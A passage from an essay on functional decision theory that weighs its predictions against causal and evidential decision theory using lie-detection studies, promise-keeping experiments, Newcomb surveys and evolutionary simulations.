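| Observer of a voluntary promise (Belot and colleagues, 2012) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 19 times the fare |

If a passenger has promised $10 for petrol in return for a lift home worth $30 to her, the case doesn't meet the minimum for any of the human drivers. She should surely still pay, because she promised or because she will see the driver again, but not because her payment is tied to the driver's forecast.

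The calculation also assumes that the agent in the desert knows what she will do in the city. The driver sees only her present state of mind, so if she sincerely expects to pay and later changes her mind at the cash machine, the driver will have treated her as honest. Suppose an agent who would refuse has only a 50% chance of foreseeing this, and otherwise promises in good faith. The 8-point gap then shrinks to 4 points, and the ride must be worth about 15 times the fare.

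The driver must also act on her impression. In *Promises on the go*, a field experiment at a German student cafeteria, 63% of participants kept a promise to pay back at least half of €4, although breaking it had no foreseeable negative consequences. In a control group that made no promise, 22% paid money back. A driver who knows that 63% of promisers pay, and who judges them as well as the average person does, can expect payment from 66% of those who strike her as honest and 59% of those who strike her as liars. Unless the minimum chance of payment she requires falls between those two figures, she should ignore her impression and rescue everyone or no one. If she does, *h* and *l* are equal, and the agent gains nothing by being someone who pays.

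### What a correct forecast may rest on

Even a reliable gap between *h* and *l* does not show that a forecast depends on the agent's decision, because the gap compares people who pay with people who refuse, and the two groups may differ in other ways. The relevant difference for the agent is how the forecast would have changed if she had decided differently.

Group membership is the clearest case. On the Dutch show, women were about 19 points more likely to share than men, and observers rated their chances of sharing about 8 points higher. Women made up 37% of the finalists, so they were roughly 47% of those who shared and 29% of those who grabbed. Multiplying that 18-point difference by the observers' 8 points gives about 1.5 points, so about a fifth of the observers' 7-point success may come from knowing who was a woman. Deciding to grab would not have changed a finalist's sex, so under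 either definition of subjunctive dependence she should ignore this part of the forecast.

Reputation is harder to classify, because a record of past choices depends on the present one only if the agent would treat this occasion like the earlier ones. Nervousness is also ambiguous. An agent may look tense because she plans to cheat, and would have looked calmer if she had decided to pay, but some people are always tense. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). A speaker who seems incompetent will probably seem so whether or not she means to keep her word, in which case deciding to pay will not make the driver trust her.

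Promises raise a similar problem. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* describes a trust game in which people who made promises were more trustworthy than those who did not. When the experimenters allowed messages but no promises, average cooperation did not fall. Cooperators were more likely to make promises, but the promises had not made anyone cooperate. A predictor who relies on promises may therefore be recognising a kind of person, which matters for an FDT agent only if being that kind of person depends on what she now decides.

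The *Golden Balls* algorithm shows that a more accurate predictor need not resemble the person it predicts more closely. It was right more often than the human viewers, who could at least imagine themselves in the finalist's place. It used averages such as how angry a face looked and how high a voice was, and didn't weigh up sharing and stealing as a finalist would. Under the strict same-function definition, its greater accuracy makes it no closer than the viewers to being the finalist's twin. Under the source-code definition, its prediction depends on the finalist's way of deciding if a finalist who decided differently would also have had a different face and voice.

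### An experiment that could tell them apart

To find out, someone would have to change how people decide and see whether the forecasts follow. Letting a coin make the choice will not do, because the coin bypasses the person's reasoning. Teaching might work:

1. **Assign lessons by lot.** Half the participants take a lesson on the reasons for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and half take one on the reasons for defecting. The lessons are equally long and equally cheerful.
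2. **Record a conversation.** Each participant then talks to a stranger for ten minutes on camera. A second draw determines who already knows that a game will follow.
3. **Play the game.** Participants choose in private, for money.
4. **Collect forecasts.** Judges who know nothing about the lessons predict each choice. One group sees only the participant's age and gender, another sees a record of games played before the lesson, and a third watches the conversation.

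Since chance determines the lesson, it has nothing to do with anyone's sex, upbringing, reputation or usual nervousness. The judges who see only a label or an old record may predict quite well, but their forecasts should be the same for both lessons. If the third group's forecasts differ, something about the new way of deciding must have shown in the conversation. The size of the dependence is then:

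(difference in forecasts between the lessons) ÷ (difference in behaviour between the lessons)

Suppose the lessons produce cooperation rates of 70% and 40%, and the judges who watch the video predict cooperation for 58% and 55%. The dependence is the 3-point difference in forecasts divided by the 30-point difference in cooperation, or 0.1. An effect that small would be hard to detect. Even if every forecast were independent, reducing the standard error of the difference in forecasts to one percentage point would take about 5,000 forecasts per lesson.

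The second draw separates two ways of predicting. If forecasts follow the lesson only among participants who knew about the game, the judges are detecting intentions. If forecasts also follow it among participants who didn't know, the judges have learned something about how these people decide before any decision is made. Vanberg (2008) separated similar explanations in *Why do people keep their promises*, which tested whether people keep promises because of what others expect or for the sake of the promise, and concluded that expectations could not explain the effect.

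This experiment measures dependence in Casper's sense, where the agent might have had a different procedure. It would not settle the dispute about strangers. If someone teaches Ann to cooperate, Bo, who has never met her, will behave as before, so *r* is zero on Casper's definition. A defender of the same-function definition can reply that the lesson gave Ann a new procedure, whereas the question was what would follow if the procedure she shared with Bo had returned a different answer. No experiment can test that, because it can't make a fixed function return a different answer.

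Researchers could still test whether Ann and Bo share a procedure at all by giving them the same forty dilemmas, with the stakes and wording varied at random, and checking whether they switch from cooperating to defecting at the same points. Most people would agree about the obvious cases, so better evidence of a common procedure would be agreement about odd ones, such as both defecting whenever the other player is a dentist. That would raise a defender's estimate of *r*, but it would not persuade a sceptic who thinks that functions only summarise behaviour.

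## Whether the theory describes how people choose

The claim that people follow FDT could mean that they compute something like its formula, that they act as if they did, or that they should act that way. Experiments can show whether people's choices match FDT's advice, but a match would not prove that they compute anything like its formula. A traveller may pay her rescuer out of guilt, without considering what he predicted. FDT could also be good advice even if nobody had ever followed it.

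Nobody works through the formula, so the most one can claim is that people reason roughly from "I will decide this" to "people like me will decide it too". *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* claims that they do. Its evidence includes the common reply to people who can't be bothered to vote: "If everyone thought like that, then nobody would vote!"

### Guessing what others will guess

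The paper also discusses a game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects random guesses, which average 50, will pick 33.3. If she expects the others to do the same, she will pick 22.2, and each further step of this reasoning lowers her pick, first to 14.8 and then on towards 0. When 19,196 people played through the Danish newspaper *Politiken* in 2005, the winning guess was 21.6, so the average guess was about 32.4.

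According to the paper, players notice their own thoughts and infer that others have had them too, which a follower of CDT cannot do. But a follower of CDT can treat her own thought of 22.2 as evidence that others had it too, and guess 14.8. She does not suppose that changing her guess would change theirs. A player who thought that everyone's guess would match hers, whatever she picked, would pick 0, the only number equal to two thirds of itself. The Danish players guessed far higher on average, so either they did not reason this way or they expected few others to match them.

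### When a player knows the other's move

In the prisoner's dilemma, the three theories can recommend different acts. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had students play the game against a series of different opponents. Sometimes the students learned the other player's move before choosing their own. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know.

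CDT recommends defecting in all three situations. EDT and FDT can both recommend defecting when the other player's move is known and cooperating when it is not. Once a player knows the other's move, her own choice is no longer evidence about it. The other player also chose without knowing her move and without predicting what she would do after learning theirs, so under FDT that move does not depend on what she does now. When neither player knows the other's move, EDT can recommend cooperating if their choices are correlated, and FDT can if their choices depend on a shared procedure.

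Shafir and Tversky offer a simpler explanation. They think people facing uncertainty often fail to consider each possibility in turn. These people violate the sure-thing principle, under which you should choose an option before you know the answer to some question if you would choose it whatever the answer turned out to be. *Non-consequential reasoning* describes the same kind of reversal in gambling. People who have just played one gamble will accept a second if they know they won the first or know they lost it, but not if they don't know the result. Nobody else's choice is involved, so FDT cannot explain this case, while Shafir and Tversky's account covers both cases.

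Concern for the other player does not explain the reversal either. A player who cares too little to cooperate in either situation when she knows which one she is in also cares too little to cooperate when she is unsure.

Shafir and Tversky also gave students a Newcomb problem. They told the students that a computer program had used each student's earlier choices to predict whether the student would take one box or two. About 65% took one box. EDT and FDT both recommend this choice, but Shafir and Tversky again attribute it to a failure to think through the possibilities. To tell the two theories apart, an experimenter could let people see that box B is full. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes, while FDT would still recommend taking one.

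### Choosing an act because it is good news

Two older experiments do separate EDT from FDT. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but do not cause it.

In the first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water, exercised, and then held it in cold water again. The experimenters told some of them that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold water better after exercise, and told the others that such people tolerate it worse. On the second trial, the students' tolerance shifted in whichever direction was supposed to indicate a long life. The case is like the smoking lesion because keeping an arm in the water doesn't make a person live longer.

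The second experiment, on voting, is more like the twin prisoner's dilemma. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of old graduate-student notes, 315 undergraduates read about an imaginary country with two parties of four million supporters each and four million independents. Some read that the independents would decide the election because both parties' supporters would turn out at the same rate. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win. One extra vote had the same causal effect in both versions, but in the second, a supporter who voted could imagine that like-minded people would vote too. More of the students who read the second version said they would vote.

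| | Cold water | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| CDT predicts | No shift | No difference between versions |
| EDT predicts | Shift towards the healthy sign | More votes when supporters decide |
| FDT predicts | No shift | More votes when supporters decide |
| Quattrone and Tversky found | Shift towards the healthy sign | More votes when supporters decide |

EDT is the only theory that predicts both results. FDT predicts the voting result if participants believed that other supporters reasoned as they did, but it does not predict the cold-water result because it treats the condition of a person's heart as fixed. The experiments count against the claim that people behave as if they followed FDT, because participants seem to have ignored the distinction that sets FDT apart from EDT.

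These studies are not conclusive. Different people took part in each, so the results do not show that any one person followed EDT throughout. Another objection, from Wikisum's notes, is that a hypothetical survey is a poor guide to what people do in a real election. And the participants in the cold-water study did not behave quite as a clear-headed follower of EDT would. If she knew that she was keeping her arm in the water to get good news, she would learn nothing about her heart from succeeding, which is the point of the tickle defence.

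Quattrone and Tversky therefore describe the result as self-deception, in which people hide from themselves that they are trying. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) argues that self-deception should not be modeled on one person deceiving another. If he is right, the students need not have had a secret strategy. Wanting to be healthy may have biased their sense of how much cold they could bear, without their calculating what their tolerance would indicate.

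Later experiments support an explanation of this kind. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) proposed that people deceive themselves when a situation is vague enough that they can see their own act as something they merely observed. In four experiments, participants tracked a dot and learned that speed was a sign of high or low intelligence. They adjusted their speed to get the flattering result only when the feedback was vague. With exact feedback, they behaved as CDT and FDT predict. The cold-water result is therefore weaker evidence against FDT than it first appears, but none of these experiments is evidence that people track dependence on a shared procedure.

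### How people answer Newcomb's problem

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, decision theorists favoured two boxes more strongly than other philosophers did. *2020 PhilPapers survey results* separately reports results for departments comparable to those in the earlier 2009 survey. In these departments, 28% of 470 philosophers favoured one box and 43% favoured two.

In 2009, 21% of 931 philosophy faculty favoured one box, 31% favoured two, and almost half gave some other answer. Among those who took a side, one-boxers made up 40% in 2009 and 39% in 2020, so the publication of FDT in 2017 made no visible difference. Most philosophy undergraduates in the 2009 survey did not take a side, and those who did were about evenly divided. Polls of people outside philosophy tend to lean towards one box.

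We can learn little from these answers about how people reason. Someone may take one box because doing so is good news, because her procedure's output determines the forecast, or because she thinks it foolish to try to outwit a predictor with such a good record. A survey that records only the choice would not distinguish these reasons. We also cannot tell whether studying decision theory turns people into two-boxers or whether two-boxers are more likely to study it.

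### Why people keep promises and refuse threats

When most people act as FDT recommends, they are keeping a promise after receiving the benefit, or refusing a threat when giving in would do them less harm. Several other theories explain this behaviour without subjunctive dependence.

One possibility is that people follow CDT but care about more than their own gain. Schwarz gives the example of a prisoner and her clone. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose the prisoner minds her clone's years as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, the prisoner's silence reduces their combined sentence from ten years to two. If the clone confesses, the combined sentence is ten years either way. Silence is never worse, so CDT recommends it. If she expects her clone to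 stay silent, CDT recommends silence as long as she minds each of the clone's years more than a ninth as much as one of her own.

Pride can similarly protect people from threats. A man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit to her has a causal reason to refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

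The economist Robert Frank, who worked on the 1993 experiment on predicting cooperation, argues that emotions such as guilt and anger act as commitments. If cheating the driver would make a traveller feel so guilty that she would pay more than $1,000 to avoid the feeling, she does best by paying him. If the driver can see this about her, he will expect to be paid and so will drive her out of the desert.

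Frank's account requires other people to recognise such emotions, which makes the emotions worth faking. Myagkov and Orbell point out in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* that people have reason both to look for cooperative partners and to persuade others that they will cooperate themselves. Since people are only slightly better than chance at catching lies, a visible conscience may bring smaller rewards than Frank's account suggests. However, guilt would make people keep their promises even if nobody else could see it.

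People may behave well to protect their reputations. If others hear that a traveller cheated her driver, they may refuse to help her next time. To find out how much reputation matters, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, compared prisoner's dilemmas that people played once with games that they repeated a fixed number of times. Some players cooperated even in the one-off games, where they had no reputation to build, so reputation cannot fully explain cooperation.

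Finally, people may stick to their plans, like McClennen's resolute chooser, who pays in the city if she resolved in the desert to do so. Gauthier similarly argues that a person has reason to keep a promise if making and keeping it is better for her than never having made it. This resembles FDT, but unlike FDT, it requires that she actually made the plan.

The explanations differ about cases in which nobody has made a relevant prediction:

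| Explanation | Pays a driver who rescues everyone? | Takes one box? | Refuses a blackmailer who threatens everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | No | Yes | Only if paying costs more |
| Caring or pride | Yes, if she cares enough about the driver | No | Yes, if she is proud enough |
| Guilt and anger | Yes, if she would feel guilty enough | No | Yes, if she is angry enough |
| Reputation | Only if others will hear of it | No | Only if others will hear of it |
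| Resolute choice | Only if she resolved to | Only if she resolved to before the prediction | Only if she resolved to |

Most people would probably feel they owed the driver his money even if he rescued everyone he met. Many students in the German cafeteria kept a promise when breaking it would have had no foreseeable downside. Guilt or concern for others explains both the feeling and the promise-keeping better than FDT does. These motives have more trouble explaining one-boxing, since taking the extra $1,000 hurts nobody. But EDT and simple confusion also explain one-boxing, so it is weak evidence for FDT.

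### FDT in an evolutionary model

A defender might reply that FDT explains why people have a conscience. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* suggests that people evolved to be trustworthy because others can partly see what they intend. To show that such dispositions can spread, it simulates a population in which agents who earn more are more likely to be copied.

In the main simulation, 10,000 agents play one-off prisoner's dilemmas. If both players cooperate, each gets 7, and if both defect, each gets 4. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Some agents always cooperate, some always defect, as CDT recommends, and the rest follow FDT. Before choosing, each player receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates that the other player also follows FDT, and otherwise defect.

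If the three types start equally common, the expected payoffs in the first generation are 6.8 for FDT followers, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. FDT followers then take over the population. They always defect when signal accuracy is 60% or less, and do no better than CDT followers. They begin to dominate at about 65% accuracy. They also take over from a starting share of about a tenth, provided that random mutation occasionally creates new FDT followers.

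The result depends on how the model defines the types. A mutant that gave off the same signal as followers of FDT but always defected would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 per game against them. They earn only 6.7 from each other, so the mutant would spread until they stopped trusting the signal. The model leaves out such impostors, although people have a strong incentive to become one.

The winners also don't need to reason as FDT does. A simple creature that cooperated with its own kind and defected against everyone else would earn exactly the same, as would a follower of CDT who cared enough about others of its own type. The simulation shows that cooperating selectively with recognisable partners can be advantageous, but Frank and Schwarz can claim the same advantage for guilt and concern for others.

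A second simulation uses Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Write H for the large prize, L for the small one and *p* for the predictor's accuracy. An agent disposed to take both boxes when both are full gets L whenever the predictor is right and H + L otherwise. An agent disposed to take one gets H when the predictor is right. When the predictor is wrong, the agent sees that the large prize is missing and takes L. The one-boxing disposition does better on average when:

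(2p − 1) × H > p × L

FDT quickly took over in three of six runs with random prizes and accuracies above 50%. The lowest accuracy in those three runs was 68.9%, at which the large prize must be at least 1.8 times the small one. At 54%, the average accuracy of people judging whether someone is lying, the large prize must be at least 6.75 times the small one.

The paper suggests that such results could settle what philosophical argument cannot. But followers of CDT deny that the act itself is rational, and a simulation that rewards dispositions cannot show that it is.

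The last simulation is the guessing game, with equal numbers of random guessers, followers of CDT and followers of FDT. At first, followers of FDT guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and followers of CDT guess 23.68. After many generations, FDT's share settles at about 78%. However, followers of CDT in the model ignore one another when they estimate the average, which the paper admits is rather shallow. If they could predict each other's guesses, both groups would guess 20 and do equally well.

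### FDT as a theory of commitment

FDT might be good advice even if it does not describe people well. Some writers think the advice is good but that FDT is not really a decision theory. They see it as a theory of commitment or, in a version close to the disposition-based theories, as a theory of which dispositions are worth having.

The argument starts from a point everyone accepts, that you should bind yourself never to pay a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people, if you can do so before he chooses his victims. Many situations are like this and you can't foresee them all, so you should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. Someone who has made this general commitment pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer, as FDT recommends, without believing that she controls the past. She can even accept, as CDT implies, that these acts are irrational when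 the time comes to do them.

Schwarz objects to FDT with the case of someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face a similar choice again. He says that of course the victim should pay. A theorist of commitment can agree that $1 is a small price and still say that the victim would have done well to become someone who refuses, before the blackmail began.

But the commitment only helps if the person would keep it. Its defenders point out that telling yourself in the evening to get up early can make you do it, so people have some power to bind their future selves. They accept that nobody knows whether someone would keep such a resolution when facing a live bomb. A commitment also cannot influence forecasts that someone has already made. Defenders reply that this rarely matters, because almost nobody has studied a person closely enough before the commitment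 to make a good forecast. But if people are that hard to read, few predictors will notice the commitment afterwards, and it will bring little benefit.

A defender of FDT can reply that a person needs no earlier commitment, because she can simply act as she would have committed herself to act. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* calls this costless commitment. A follower of CDT who wants the driver to trust her must find a way to bind herself, such as agreeing to forfeit her savings if she doesn't pay, whereas a follower of FDT intends to pay anyway and can honestly say so.

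The two views have much the same implications for a traveller who thinks ahead, since she can form the intention to pay while she is still in the desert. They differ for someone who reaches the city without that intention. A theory of commitment gives her no reason to pay, because she has made no commitment, but under FDT she has a reason if the driver's forecast depended on how she would decide. The reply therefore shows that people could follow FDT, but it doesn't give them a reason to accept FDT's view of what depends on their choice.

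### Following the theory some of the time

People who try to follow FDT will sometimes fail, and how much this harms them depends on how the predictor uses the forecast. Suppose the driver can tell exactly how likely a traveller is to pay his $1,000 fare. If the trip costs the driver $300, he will take anyone who is more than 30% likely to pay. A traveller with a 20% chance of paying is left to die, while one with a 40% chance gets home and pays $400 on average. A perfectly reliable traveller also gets home but pays the full $1,000, so he does worse than the 40% traveller. If the traveller could decide by a suitable lottery, FDT itself would recommend paying just often enough to get the ride.

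Partial resistance to blackmail can be much less useful. Let *y* be the chance that the victim will pay $1,000, and let K be what it costs the blackmailer if the victim refuses. Threatening the victim is profitable when:

y × $1,000 > (1 − y) × K

In Yudkowsky and Soares's case, refusal costs the blackmailer $1,000,000, so she needs to be more than 99.9% sure of payment. A victim with even a 1% chance of refusing is safe from a blackmailer who can see this. But if carrying out the threat costs only $10, the blackmailer should threaten anyone who is more than 1% likely to pay. A victim who refuses nine times out of ten will still receive threats and usually suffer the consequences, so she might have done better to pay every time.

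A half-hearted follower of FDT can do worse than a follower of CDT when people lose little by making threats. Someone who admires the theory but expects to give in under pressure should consider this before deciding to stand firm.

### When others know that someone follows FDT

Being reliable can also attract people who exploit it. A commenter on Casper's essay developed the case of a driver who strands people so that he can charge for rescuing them. A follower of CDT is safe from him because she could not credibly promise to pay. A follower of FDT who recognises the trap would also refuse, since the driver sets it only for people who will pay. He therefore has a strong incentive to look like an honest driver.

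Followers of FDT then have an incentive to look like followers of CDT, but this makes it harder for honest drivers to trust them. The reader adds a kind driver who rescues followers of CDT for free, knowing they can't promise anything, but demands money from followers of FDT. Anyone who expected more traps than genuine accidents might prefer to become a follower of CDT, as the reader was inclined to do.

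How many traps it would take depends on the price. Suppose that both honest and dishonest drivers demand a tenth of the traveller's income for life, worth $200,000 in total, and that dying would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. Let *e* be her chance of a genuine accident and *s* the chance that someone will strand her if she is known to pay. If she can't tell the two apart, being a payer is better when:

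(e + s) × $200,000 < e × $1,000,000

This holds as long as traps are less than four times as common as accidents. With the original fare of $1,000, traps would have to be more than 999 times as common for her to do better as someone who refuses. So exploitation is a serious worry mainly when the demand is large compared with what the traveller stands to lose.

In everyday life, the main danger may be people who falsely claim to think like those they deal with. If someone cooperates with anyone who professes FDT, a cheat can exploit them by professing it too. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* argues that the theory is worth spreading because people who know it could trust each other more. But one sceptic suspects that the best strategy is to always praise one-boxing, then take both boxes the first time the stakes are high enough. Unless people can tell sincere followers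 of FDT from those with this plan, teaching the theory more widely will give them little more reason to trust each other.
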